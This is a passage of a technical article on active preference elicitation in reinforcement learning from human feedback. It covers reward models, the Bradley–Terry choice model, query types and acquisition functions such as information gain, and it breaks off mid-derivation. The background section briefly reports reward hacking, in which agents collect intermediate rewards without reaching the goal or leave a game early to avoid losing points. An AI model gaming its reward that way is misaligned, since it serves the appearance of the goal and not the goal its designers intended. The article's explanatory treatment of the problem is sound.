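# Active preference elicitation in reinforcement learning from human feedback

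## Background: learning a goal by asking questions

Active preference elicitation teaches a machine what a person wants by letting the machine choose which questions to ask. Usually the person sees two behaviours and says which is better. The methods belong to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the branch of machine learning in which people's judgements replace a goal that a programmer wrote in advance. Researchers have tried them on robots, simulated control tasks and language models, hoping to learn what the person wants from few answers because answers are expensive to collect.

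### Policies, trajectories and rewards

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, which may be a robot or a piece of software, by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state (for a robot arm, the positions of its joints and of the things around it) and takes an action. The rule by which it chooses actions is its policy. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish, and a short piece of a trajectory is a segment. A reward function $R$ gives every pair of state and action a number. The score of a whole trajectory $\tau$, its return, adds those numbers up:

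$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(s_h, a_h)$$

Here $s_h$ and $a_h$ are the state and action at step $h$, $H$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Values of $\gamma$ below 1 make later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected return.

That procedure doesn't check whether the reward function was the right one. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain that success is hard to define, and that a signal given only at the moment of success may come too rarely for the agent to learn from. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for things that usually go along with success, and the agent learns to collect those. The survey's examples of this problem, usually called reward hacking, include agents that chased intermediate rewards without ever reaching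 the goal and agents that left a game early to avoid losing points.

A hand-written reward can also fail by leaving something out. In an experiment in *Active Reward Learning* (Daniel, Viering and colleagues, 2014), a real robot hand had to pick up a small cardboard box weighted with metal bars. For comparison, the researchers hand-wrote a simple reward function that aimed for a certain total force across the fingertips. The robot learned to lift the box but not to keep it in its original orientation, which the researchers also wanted. That requirement is awkward to express in terms of fingertip forces, but anyone watching could have pointed out the failure immediately.

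One could instead show the agent what to do and use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function that would explain the demonstrations. But several reward functions usually explain the same demonstrations, and, as Kaufmann and colleagues note, people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. There are also tasks that nobody can demonstrate well. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares this to sports coaching. A coach typically cannot perform at the athlete's level, but the coach's comments still help. Similarly, a person who compares an agent's behaviours only needs to be able to judge them.

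### Once round the loop

The system records the agent's trajectories as it acts under its current policy. It then builds a query from the recordings, typically two segments. The person watches both and picks one, and the system adds that choice to its existing labels. The reward model is the system's estimate of the reward function the person has in mind. The system refits it to all the labels so that preferred segments tend to score higher than rejected ones. The policy then trains on the reward model's scores as if they were the true reward. This changes the agent's behaviour, and the system uses recordings of the new behaviour for the next round of queries.

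The reward model makes this practical. If a person scored every action directly, training would have to wait for each score, and people are bad at giving consistent numbers thousands of times. With a reward model, the agent can practise on behaviour that nobody has labelled, and the person can answer later or in batches. The drawback is that the policy trains against an estimate that shifts each time new labels arrive.

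### What "active" adds

The simplest version of the loop draws its pairs at random. An active learner ranks the possible queries by how useful it expects the answers to be, and asks the highest-ranked ones. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, illustrates the gain with a classifier that learns which of two overlapping clusters each of 400 points belongs to. After 30 labels, its accuracy was 70% if the labelled points were drawn at random and 90% if they were the ones it was least sure about. This toy problem is well suited to showing the effect. The gain was smaller but still useful on a real problem, telling newsgroup posts about baseball from posts about hockey, where accuracy after 30 labels was 81% with chosen posts and 73% with random ones.

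The system can pick candidate queries from a pool of existing items, such as recordings the agent made while training, or construct them from scratch, an idea that goes back to work by Dana Angluin in 1988. Construction gives the system far more freedom, but it can produce queries that people are unable to answer. Settles describes a 1992 attempt to train a handwriting recogniser this way, in which many of the images the learner generated were hybrids of several characters that the human labellers could not read. This problem does not arise when no human has to read the query. Settles also describes a laboratory robot that designed its own yeast experiments and cut the cost of materials a hundredfold compared with experiments generated at random.

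For behaviour, the choice between picking and constructing queries depends largely on whether a simulator is available. With a simulator, the system can start two policies from any state and show the person the results. Physical robots are more constrained. Daniel and colleagues considered letting their system request the most informative grasp outcome, but decided against it because the system did not know which movements would produce a given outcome or whether the outcome was physically possible. Instead, it chose among grasps it had already tried. Most RLHF systems similarly build their queries from trajectories that training already produces. As a result, a person may have to compare two kinds of failure early in training, when the agent does everything poorly.

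### Why answers are scarce

A choice between two options carries little information, and information theory says how little. If the system expects the person to choose the first option with probability $p$, the answer carries at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This reaches its maximum of one bit at $p = 1/2$. When the system is already 90% sure what the person will say, the answer is worth at most 0.47 bits, and when it is certain, the question was a waste of time. Under ideal conditions, with no mistakes and with every question splitting the remaining possibilities in half, twenty answers can single out one reward function among $2^{20}$, or about a million. That sounds like a lot. But a reward function with only five weights, each of which can take sixteen values, already comes in exactly that many versions, and real questions never split the possibilities so neatly.

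Because a comparison yields at most one bit of information, Daniel and colleagues asked for numerical ratings instead. They cite a classic review by the psychologist George Miller, who estimated that people can transmit between 1.6 and 3.9 bits about a simple one-dimensional stimulus. A rating can also show that one behaviour is far better than another, which a choice between them cannot. But people use rating scales inconsistently, so Daniel and colleagues had to account for the resulting noise in their model. Comparisons have remained the most common kind of query, largely because they are easier to give and depend less on each person's sense of what a "7" means.

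Labelling also takes a person's time, often more than one would guess. Settles reports that marking up recorded speech word by word can take ten times as long as the recording, and marking up individual sounds 400 times as long. Judging behaviour is slow too, because someone has to watch it. Comparing two ten-second clips takes at least twenty seconds if the person watches one after the other, and yields at most one bit of information. People also get tired and bored, and Kaufmann and colleagues point to evidence that the order of the questions affects the answers and that overloaded respondents may decline to choose. Later labels may well be worth less than early ones, even if they take as long to collect.

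### Where the methods came from

The oldest strand is preference elicitation for decision support, where a program helps someone choose among options and has to find out what they value. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, treated the person's utility function (roughly, what a reward function is to an agent) as unknown, with a probability distribution over it. Their program kept asking questions until the expected loss from acting on its current recommendation fell below a threshold set in advance. Later work keeps returning to the idea behind this rule, that the system needs to know only enough to decide well. In *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, Craig Boutilier argues that a person's feelings about an outcome do not matter if it cannot happen in the case at hand, and that even relevant information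 is not worth having when obtaining it takes more effort than the improvement in the decision justifies. Viappiani and Boutilier later found that, under quite general conditions, the best set of options to recommend to someone is also the best set to ask them to choose from.

Decision-support programs mostly choose among existing options, but a reinforcement learner has to produce its own, since a good policy does not exist until training has found it. Groups around Riad Akrour and Weiwei Cheng independently brought preferences into reinforcement learning in 2011. In the same year, *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) restated inverse reinforcement learning as a preference elicitation problem. Akrour's group had robot swarms in mind, where a designer can recognise when the swarm as a whole is doing the right thing but does not know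 what reward each robot should get for its part. In the group's method, the agent demonstrated a policy, an expert ranked it against the best demonstration so far, and the agent updated its model of the expert and tried again.

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) published the active version, *APRIL*, a year later. The agent scored each possible new demonstration by the expected value of the better of two trajectories, that one and the current favourite, averaged over the utility functions that fitted the expert's earlier rankings. It then showed the expert the one with the highest score. They tested the method on a simulated cancer treatment, in which the policy sets drug doses over twelve months, and on "mountain car", a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. On both, the method needed about 15 rankings to match inverse reinforcement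 learning, which had started with an expert's demonstration.

Learning these two tasks from so little feedback was impressive, but the expert was a simulated teacher, a program that ranked trajectories by a fixed rule, so its answers were unaffected by fatigue. Akrour and colleagues also didn't test the same learning method with random queries on these tasks, so the results show that a couple of dozen bits can be enough, but not that careful choice of queries was the reason. They did make that comparison in a separate artificial test, where random choice caught up as the number of dimensions rose from 10 to 100.

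Also in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli compared chosen queries with random ones on full control tasks in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. They wanted queries that a person could judge quickly, so they used pairs of short trajectories that began in the same state. No natural pool of such pairs exists, so they generated them in a simulator. The method inferred the expert's policy directly, without using a reward function. On mountain car, 50 chosen queries did as well as more than 500 random ones. Choosing the queries also helped a lot with balancing a pole on a cart. It helped only slightly on the other two tasks, swinging a two-link robot up into a handstand and keeping a bicycle upright.

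Wilson and colleagues' explanation for the difference suggests when active methods help. On the first two tasks, large regions of the policy space produce nearly identical behaviour, so a random pair often shows the expert the same thing twice. On the handstand task, random queries found the target after about 25 questions, so active selection could save few. On the bicycle task, they had restricted the starting states to near-balanced ones, where good and bad riding are easy to tell apart, so random pairs were already informative. The expert was again a program.

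Daniel and colleagues used a real robot and a human rater. Their system asked for a rating only when its uncertainty about a grasp was larger than noise in the ratings would explain. Over three trials of 150 attempts each, the person gave 6, 12 and 27 ratings, and the robot learned a good grasp every time. The third trial needed more ratings because a thumb joint failed partway through, and the robot had to find a new grip unlike any that had been rated. The reward model from the first trial was then enough to teach the robot to grasp a wooden pestle with no further ratings. The experiment was small, but it shows that the approach can work on a physical robot.

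In 2017 the work divided into two lines. In robotics, Sadigh and colleagues designed each comparison so that the answer would rule out as many candidate reward functions as possible. In deep learning, Christiano and colleagues trained neural networks on people's comparisons of short trajectory segments. The second line later extended to language models, where a written response replaces the trajectory. The name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" caught on there for what earlier researchers had called preference-based reinforcement learning.

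### The user, the annotator and the bystander

Most of this literature uses "the expert" or "the human" as a single label for at least three kinds of people. The case for choosing questions carefully is different for each.

The user is the person the system serves and can question, such as someone with a robot in the kitchen. Only the user can say what they want, but they have limited patience for answering questions. Active methods have the most to offer here, because each query has to be worth the user's time.

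Paid annotators answer on behalf of other people, usually under written instructions. A developer can get more labels by hiring more annotators, so the number of answers depends on the budget, and the developer must weigh a carefully chosen query against buying answers to several random ones. A separate problem is that the annotators' choices may not match those of the people who will eventually use the system. Better queries do not solve this, since they only measure the annotators' preferences more precisely.

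A system's actions also affect bystanders, who are never asked about their preferences. When Chajewska and colleagues wrote that rational decisions require knowing the utility function of "the person affected by the decisions", they could assume that this person was available to answer questions. When a self-driving car overtakes a cyclist, the decision affects the cyclist too, who probably has more to lose from a bad one than the passenger does. But the car is near the cyclist for only a few seconds and has no way to show two clips and wait for a choice.

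## From an answer to a belief about the reward

An answer such as "I prefer A" is evidence about the person's reward function, but not proof, because people sometimes misjudge clips, lose interest or press the wrong button. The system therefore needs a model of how likely each answer would be under each reward function the person might have. It then uses Bayes' rule to turn the answers into a belief, a probability distribution over those reward functions.

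### The Bradley–Terry model

Most work on preference learning uses a model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $R(A)$ and $R(B)$ are the returns of two trajectories under the person's reward function, the chance that the person picks A is

$$P(A \mid R, \beta) = \frac{e^{\beta R(A)}}{e^{\beta R(A)} + e^{\beta R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

The rationality coefficient $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they become certain to choose the trajectory with the higher return. For values in between, mistakes are common when the two returns are close and rare when they are far apart. The second form of the formula shows that the choice probability depends on the returns only through their difference.

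For a fixed answer, this probability is the likelihood of each candidate reward function. If $q_i$ is the $i$-th query and $y_i$ the label the person gave, the new belief is

$$b_i(R) \propto P(y_i \mid q_i, R)\; b_{i-1}(R)$$

where the sign $\propto$ means that the system rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, uses this rule for almost every kind of question discussed below and changes only the likelihood. The rule depends on the assumption that an answer reflects the current query and the reward function, and nothing the person saw or said earlier.

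Suppose a robot has to pass someone in a corridor. In trajectory A it slows down and swings wide, and in trajectory B it keeps its speed and passes close. The person may be careful, indifferent or hurried, and the robot starts with no idea which. The numbers below use $\beta = 1$.

| Reward function | Return of A minus return of B | Chance of answering "A" | Belief at the start | After "A" | After "A", "A" | After "A", "B" |
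|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | +2 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Hurried | −2 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.23 |

The column after one "A" comes from multiplying each starting probability by the chance of that answer, which gives 0.29, 0.17 and 0.04, and then dividing each by their total, 0.50, which gives 0.59, 0.33 and 0.08. The answer nearly rules out the hurried reward function but leaves the probability of the indifferent one unchanged, because an indifferent person says "A" with probability 0.50, the same as the total. The last two columns assume a second question about a different pair with the same reward differences. If the robot repeated the first question instead, the person would probably repeat the first answer, and the robot would learn much less than the table suggests. If the two answers point in opposite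 directions, indifference becomes the best explanation.

Many systems search for the single reward function under which the recorded labels are most likely, instead of maintaining a belief over possible reward functions. They can train the policy on this estimate, but it doesn't show how sure the system should be, which the system needs to know to decide what to ask next.

### Other questions a person can answer

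Asking someone to choose between two clips is only the simplest option. The table below gives the most information an answer to each kind of question can carry. Real answers carry less, because these limits assume that every possible answer is equally likely and that nobody makes mistakes.

| Question | Upper limit (bits) | Main cost to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two is better? | 1 | Watching two clips |
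| The same, with "about equal" allowed | 1.6 | Deciding what counts as equal |
| Which of four is best? | 2 | Watching four clips |
| Rank four from best to worst | 4.6 | Watching four clips and remembering them |
| How much better is A than B? (slider with 21 positions) | 4.4 | Judging the size of a difference |
| Is this one bad, neutral or good? | 1.6 | Keeping to a steady standard |
| Rate this one from 1 to 10 | 3.3 | Keeping to a finer standard |
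| Which of two is better, and which of seven features matters most? | 3.8 | Answering twice, and understanding the features |
| Which of two groups is better? | 1 | Looking through many clips |

The "about equal" button lets people report that they have no preference between two clips. Without it, they have to pick one arbitrarily, and the system records the pick as a preference. In the corridor example, indifference showed up only through contradictory answers, whereas an "about equal" answer would be direct evidence of it.

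With more than two options, the Bradley–Terry formula keeps its numerator, and its denominator sums the same exponential over all the options. One can treat a ranking as a series of such choices, in which the person picks the best option, then the best of the rest, and so on. With ten-second clips, picking the best of four takes at least 40 seconds and yields at most two bits, the same rate as a choice between two. Ranking all four takes the same viewing time and yields at most 4.6 bits. The middle places are often near-ties, so the real advantage of ranking is smaller, but someone who has watched four clips can usually say more than which one they liked best.

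A slider answer gives more information than a choice between the same two clips. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) let people drag a slider between the clips to show how much better one is than the other. In Bıyık's version of the model, a person who answers without noise moves the slider in proportion to the difference in reward, until the slider reaches its end. The difference at which this happens varies from person to person, so the system has to infer it along with the reward function. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the robot's speed and its distance from a stove, a noise-free choice rules out all the weights on one side of a plane, while a noise-free slider answer short of the ends leaves only the weights on a single plane. Bıyık proves that, without noise, the worst-case error after slider answers is never larger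 than after choices on the same pairs.

People do not place sliders that precisely. If a person's placement varies by about 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, an answer carries at most a little over two bits, and if it varies by 0.3, at most about one. Even so, two user studies by Wilde and colleagues, which included a task where a robot served drinks, suggested that people taught the robot more effectively with the slider.

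Ratings apply to one trajectory at a time. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats a rating as a trajectory paired with a number from a fixed interval, and lists it among six kinds of feedback that include corrections and demonstrations. A coarser scale reduces the noise that Daniel and colleagues had to allow for in their ratings. Bıyık describes work on a powered leg exoskeleton in which the wearer labelled each gait as, for example, bad, neutral or good, and also compared it with the previous one. The model puts thresholds between the labels, and the probability of a label is the probability that the reward plus noise falls between two neighbouring thresholds. The wearer has to walk in every gait the system asks about, so it helps that a "bad" label marks a region the system should mostly avoid. Comparisons alone would not show that both gaits in a pair were unpleasant.

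#### Asking for the reason

A person who prefers one drive to another often knows why. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, followed each comparison with a question about which feature was most responsible for the preference. Their simulated car had seven features, including its speed, its distance from other cars and its position in the lane. If $w_f$ is the weight on feature $f$ and $\Phi_f(A)$ is the total of that feature along trajectory A, the chance that the person names $f$ is

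$$P(f \mid w, q) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta_f\, w_f\, |\Phi_f(A) - \Phi_f(B)|\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(\beta_f\, w_j\, |\Phi_j(A) - \Phi_j(B)|\right)}$$

where $\beta_f$ is a rationality coefficient for this kind of question. A feature is a likely answer if the person cares about it and the two drives differ in it. So if two drives differ greatly in distance from other cars and only slightly in speed, and the person still names speed, the weight on speed must be large.

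Ten students with at least a year's driving experience answered 20 queries of each type, and the researchers learned one reward function from the plain comparisons and another from the comparisons with reasons. In new situations, the participants chose the drive based on the second reward function 74% of the time. A query with a reason contains two questions, though, so this shows an advantage per query but doesn't establish one per minute. The method needs features that people can understand, which rules out most features that a neural network learns.

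In a pilot study, Basu and colleagues found that the rationality coefficient that best fitted people's comparisons was 1.6 when they only compared and 5.65 when they also gave reasons. This may be partly because the system chose easier pairs, which differed in only a few features, when people gave reasons. But participants also said that naming features helped them compare.

People could skip the feature question if they were unsure. In simulations with one true reward function, allowing skips raised the final probability on the true weights from 0.012 to 0.016. When the system also accounted for possible skips in choosing its queries, that probability fell to 0.003. The researchers had expected a more accurate model of the person to help, and suspected that it interacted badly with their particular way of scoring queries.

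#### Comparing whole groups

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lets people compare many clips at once. Its interface arranges the agent's recorded behaviours in a circular chart, with similar ones next to each other. The user picks two groups, removes any clips that don't fit, and says which group is closer to the desired behaviour. The system converts this answer into ordinary pairwise labels. With groups of five and eight clips, it draws eight pairs, enough for every clip to appear at least once. Drawing all forty possible pairs often left the trained policy stuck at a mediocre solution.

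Ten people who worked with reinforcement learning used this interface and a standard pairwise one for 21 minutes each to teach a simulated one-legged robot to hop. They produced 86.7% more preferences with groups than with pairs, and 10.8% of the group preferences were wrong, compared with 12.8% of the pairwise ones. The policies trained from groups also scored higher on average, but ten participants were too few for the difference to be statistically significant. Most participants found the new interface more efficient but harder to use.

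The researchers also ran simulations in which a program made the choices. Policies trained on interactive group comparisons scored 69% higher than those trained on pairs. But when the number of preferences was held equal, the remaining advantage was not significant, and groups chosen by the system alone did worse than pairs. So most of the benefit probably comes from collecting labels faster. Labels from the same group are also not fully independent. If someone misjudges a group of eight, the reward model receives several wrong labels from a single mistake, and a Bayesian update that counts them as separate answers will leave too little uncertainty about the reward.

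### Letting the system choose the kind of question

If the system has a likelihood for each kind of question, it can compare them by expected information gain, the expected reduction in its uncertainty about the reward function after an answer. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, did this for comparisons, demonstrations and emergency stops, where the person watches the robot's planned trajectory and picks the moment to halt it. They used Jeon, Milli and Dragan's idea that all such feedback is a noisy choice from some set, which has two members for a comparison and, in effect, includes everything the person could have done for a demonstration.

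Demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when the demonstrator was skilled. But when Ghosal and colleagues lowered the rationality coefficient equally for both, comparisons became more informative. A clumsy demonstrator picks almost at random from a huge set of possible behaviors, most of which reveal little about the reward. In a comparison, the system has already chosen two trajectories that bear on what it needs to learn, so even an unreliable answer is about something useful.

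Bıyık argues, as is commonly advised, that the most efficient order is to start with demonstrations and then refine the result with comparisons. But simulations by Ghosal and colleagues suggest that this depends on who is demonstrating and with what controls. In their test with seven people, who had to steer through a grid with deliberately slippery controls, the system learned better rewards when it estimated a separate rationality coefficient for each kind of feedback than when it set them all to 1. The benefit was especially large when the system could also choose which kind of feedback to request.

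The calculation leaves out the person's time and effort, as Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge. A demonstration that provides twice as much information as a comparison is a worse use of the person's time if it takes five times as long. Dividing the expected information by the expected time would account for this, but not for how tiring each kind of question is.

### Storing the belief

With three candidate reward functions, a belief is a list of three numbers. Ghosal and colleagues could still use a list for the 1,000 candidates in their grid world. Lists quickly become impractical as the reward function gains more weights, because each added weight multiplies the number of candidates by the number of values that weight can take.

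For rewards that are weighted sums of features, the usual solution is to keep a sample of weight vectors, often drawn with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The algorithm starts from some weights and repeatedly proposes a small random change. It always accepts a change that makes the weights more probable given the answers so far, and it accepts other changes less often the more they lower that probability. After many steps, the visited weights are distributed according to the belief. To predict how the person will answer a new question, the system averages the Bradley–Terry probability over the sample.

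A weighted sum of features cannot represent every reward. Bıyık gives the example of teaching a robot a variant of mini-golf with eight targets of different value. A reward that was linear in the direction of the shot could only rise or fall from one side to the other, so it could never favour a target in the middle. One could add more features by hand, but a Gaussian process avoids having to guess which. It treats the rewards of all trajectories as jointly Gaussian, with high correlation between trajectories that have similar features. Learning that the person likes one shot therefore raises the estimated reward for similar shots, and the uncertainty stays large in directions the person has not yet judged.

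The update is harder here because a Gaussian belief multiplied by the likelihood of a choice is no longer Gaussian. Bıyık uses the Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable rewards and fits a new Gaussian around them, narrower where the probability falls off more steeply. Each comparison adds two rows and two columns to the matrix the method uses. The method works best with few features, so it suits a robot with a handful of meaningful measurements better than one that learns from camera images.

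Neural networks can represent far more complicated rewards, but they have thousands of weights or more, and sampling those directly is slow. The common substitute is an ensemble, in which the system trains several networks on the same labels from different random starting points and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. This is simple, but the system has to train every network, and five networks approximate a belief fairly roughly.

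#### A Kalman filter for reward models

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, found a cheaper way to keep a belief over a neural network. Their method, PreferenceEKF, relies on the observation that training usually moves a network's weights in a small number of important directions. It works like this:

1. The system trains a network briefly on eight labelled pairs and records its weights along the way.
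2. From these records it extracts 200 directions in which the weights varied most. Any setting of the network that it considers from now on is a fixed starting point plus some combination of these directions.
3. It keeps a Gaussian belief over the 200 coordinates. For a network of the size they used, the full set of weights would need a covariance matrix with tens of millions of entries, but 200 coordinates need only 40,000.
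4. After each new answer, an extended Kalman filter updates the belief. This is an old method from navigation and signal processing that replaces a curved relationship, here the Bradley–Terry formula, with a straight line near the current estimate.

The update uses only the latest answer, because the belief already summarizes the earlier ones. An ensemble has to retrain on all the answers. PreferenceEKF was about five times as fast as an ensemble of five networks. It took 12 minutes to choose and learn from 60 queries, while a careful sampling method applied to the network's last layer took 13 hours.

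Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 simulated tasks, including walking robots, a robot hand and mazes. A program gave the answers, some of them wrong. PreferenceEKF predicted held-out answers significantly better than the ensemble over the course of learning, and about as well as the slow sampling method. Both results held when every method drew only five networks from its belief.

PreferenceEKF did slightly better when it chose its questions by information gain than when it drew them at random, but the difference was not significant ($p = 0.077$). The ensemble gained much more from choosing its questions, but on the reported averages it still did worse than PreferenceEKF with random ones. In these tests, improving how the belief was stored helped more than improving how questions were chosen. Some of PreferenceEKF's advantage was present before the first query, since it already predicted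 answers better after the eight initial labels, possibly because it fitted those labels less closely.

The better predictions also did not lead to better behaviour. Policies trained on the different methods' reward models performed about equally well. It is unclear whether 200 directions, or even several thousand, would be enough for the much larger reward models used with language models.

### Where the answer model breaks

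All these methods update correctly only if people answer roughly as the likelihood predicts. People often don't, and the consequences depend on how their answers differ from its predictions.

#### Lapses and overconfidence

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a mistake about two very different options is almost impossible, but people look away or mix up left and right even on easy questions. Such mistakes do the most damage when the assumed rationality coefficient is high. Suppose the person in the corridor is hurried, but answers "A" to the first question by accident and "B" to every later one. With $\beta = 1$, the hurried reward function becomes the most probable after three correct answers. With $\beta = 5$, it takes fourteen, because the first answer has a probability of only about 1 in 22,000 under the hurried reward function, so almost any other explanation fits it better.

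One repair is to assume that some fraction of answers, $\varepsilon$, are pure guesses:

$$P(A) = (1 - \varepsilon)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(R(A) - R(B))}} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, every answer has a probability of at least 5%, and the system with $\beta = 5$ recovers after four correct answers instead of fourteen. Christiano and colleagues made this assumption in 2017. Zhou and Biyik got a similar effect by adding noise to the Kalman filter's predictions, but they found the method sensitive to the amount. The system overfitted to the labels with too little noise and hardly learned with too much.

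The other repair is to get $\beta$ right. Ghosal and colleagues gave people (or simulated people) a known reward function, asked them to answer as if it were their own, and fitted the coefficient to their answers. In simulation, twenty of these calibration answers were enough for the system to do nearly as well as if it had known the true coefficient. The exercise is artificial, because someone pretending to want something may be more or less careful than someone who really wants it. If calibration is impossible, they recommend guessing low, because when a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of their true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed coefficient grows, whereas a low coefficient only slows learning if they make none.

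#### Framing, order and other biases

Unlike random errors, a consistent bias doesn't average out over many questions. If someone leans towards whichever clip comes first, a system that always shows the faster trajectory first will learn that they like speed. The designer can shuffle the positions, which turns the bias into noise, or show some pairs both ways round and add a term to the model for the preference for first place. The order in which someone tries the options can be harder to shuffle. In the exoskeleton work, each gait was compared with the one just before it, so growing tiredness would always count against the newer gait.

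The information an interface shows can also bias users' answers. Kompatscher and colleagues hid the reward model's predictions from users to keep them from simply agreeing with those predictions. Their interface does show which behaviour the user preferred in past comparisons. This helps users keep track, but it could also encourage them to stay consistent with an early mistake.

Other biases affect how people judge what happens in a clip. Ghosal and colleagues simulated demonstrators who cared too much about immediate rewards, noticed only the most intense moments, or were too optimistic about what would happen next. They then fitted a rationality coefficient as if the demonstrators were merely noisy. This reduced the damage from the first two biases, though often by less than a correct model of the bias would have, and made no difference for optimism. Treating a bias as noise makes the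 system more cautious but does not correct the bias itself. To correct it in the right direction, the designer has to know the bias is there and model it specifically.

#### Preferences that form during the questions

The Bayesian update assumes the person had the reward function all along. Basu and colleagues point out that people may not know what they want until they see it. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, people expected to want a self-driving car that drove like them, but preferred a more defensive one. Participants in the feature study said that the questions helped them understand how the car worked. They may well have answered the twentieth question by different standards than the first.

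If that happens, early answers are evidence about a preference that the person no longer has. The simplest fix is to show people a wide range of behaviour before recording any answers, as the training period in the groupwise study did to some extent. Another is to give old answers less weight. The Kalman filter can do this by adding a little uncertainty to the belief before each update. Zhou and Bıyık set this amount very low, mainly to prevent overfitting, but a larger value would let the estimate follow a changing preference. If the value is too large, the system loses information from old answers faster than it gains information from new ones. Bıyık also models preferences that shift predictably with what the robot has just done. In that work, the person picks a trajectory and then chooses among continuations of it.

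None of this helps if the questions create the preference, because the belief then has no existing preference to converge on. The person might have settled on a different preference if the system had asked the questions in a different order. Repeating the questions on another day, in a different order, would at least show whether the answers stay the same.

#### Reward functions that no answers can tell apart

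Different reward functions can predict the same answers to every question. Adding a constant to the return of every trajectory leaves the differences between returns unchanged, so comparisons cannot reveal it. Bıyık removes this ambiguity by fixing the reward of an arbitrary reference point at zero. The scale is also ambiguous, because doubling the rewards and halving $\beta$ gives the same choice probabilities. Fixing either $\beta$ or the overall size of the weights removes this second ambiguity.

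These ambiguities are mostly harmless, since the same policy is best either way. The exception is a constant added to the reward at every step when the agent can end an episode early. A positive constant makes it worthwhile to keep going as long as possible, and a negative one makes it worthwhile to stop. The constant cancels out when all the clips in the system's queries have the same length, so equal-length clips from the middle of an episode cannot show which of these the person wants, and the system would have to ask about endings.

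Pooling answers from several people creates a different kind of ambiguity. In the corridor example, suppose half the answers come from a careful person and half from a hurried one. About half will be "A", as they would be from one indifferent person, and the belief will settle on a reward function that suits neither. This may be why no method did well when Zhou and Biyik tried labels from a crowd of real people. They blame the mix of preferences, which a Gaussian belief with a single peak cannot represent, although errors in the labels could have contributed. In that test, none of the methods did better with chosen questions than with random ones. Recording who gave each answer would help, and so would fitting a separate reward function to each group. Bıyık uses rankings for this purpose because a ranking shows several of one person's preferences together, unlike separate pairwise choices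 from unnamed people.

Finally, a system cannot learn about a feature that never differs between the two trajectories in a query. If both trajectories in every pair keep the same distance from the person, a thousand answers will leave the weight on distance as uncertain as it was at the start.

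## Choosing the question that teaches most

An acquisition function gives each candidate query a score for how useful its answer is likely to be. If $b$ is the current belief and $a$ the acquisition function, the system asks

$$q^* = \arg\max_q\, a(q, b)$$

After the answer, it updates $b$ and scores the candidates again. This procedure is greedy because it looks for the best next question and ignores what might follow. Finding the best series of questions is NP-hard, so researchers do it exactly only in tiny problems. Greedy selection is the usual substitute, and Wilde and colleagues list volume removal and information gain among the scores used with it. Such scores can rank the same questions very differently.

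The corridor example shows why. As before, the return for swinging wide (A) minus the return for passing close (B) is +2 for a careful person, 0 for an indifferent one and −2 for a hurried one, so they answer "A" with probability 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12. The robot starts out considering the three types equally likely.

### Being unsure of the answer is not enough

Perhaps the most obvious idea is to ask the question whose answer the system finds hardest to predict. Let $\bar p$ be the chance of the answer "A", averaged over the belief. Predictive entropy scores a query by

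$$a_{\text{PE}}(q) = H(\bar p), \qquad \bar p = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim b}\left[P(A \mid q, R)\right]$$

where $H$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome in bits. In the corridor, $\bar p = (0.88 + 0.50 + 0.12)/3 = 0.50$, so the query gets the highest possible score, one bit.

If the robot shows trajectory A twice and asks which version is better, all three kinds of person would pick at random. $\bar p$ is again 0.50 and the score is again one bit, but the answer would reveal nothing about which kind of person is answering. Predictive entropy works well when the labeller knows the right answer and the uncertainty is all in the system's prediction, as with Settles's two clusters of points. With preferences, the person may also be unsure.

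Volume removal has the same weakness, although it starts from a different idea. Each answer multiplies the probability of every reward function by the likelihood of that answer, which is less than one. If the system doesn't rescale the results to add up to 1, the total shrinks, and the amount lost is the "volume" that the answer has removed. The expected loss is

$$a_{\text{VR}}(q) = \mathbb{E}_y\left[1 - \mathbb{E}_{R \sim b}\,P(y \mid q, R)\right] = 2\bar p\,(1 - \bar p)$$

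for a choice between two options. Both the corridor query and the query with identical trajectories score $2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. In the identical case, every reward function loses exactly half its weight, so rescaling brings back the belief the robot started with. In fact, for two options, volume removal and predictive entropy always rank queries the same way, because both depend only on $\bar p$ and both peak at one half.

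Information gain corrects this by subtracting the person's own uncertainty:

$$a_{\text{IG}}(q) = H(\bar p) - \mathbb{E}_{R \sim b}\left[H\big(P(A \mid q, R)\big)\right]$$

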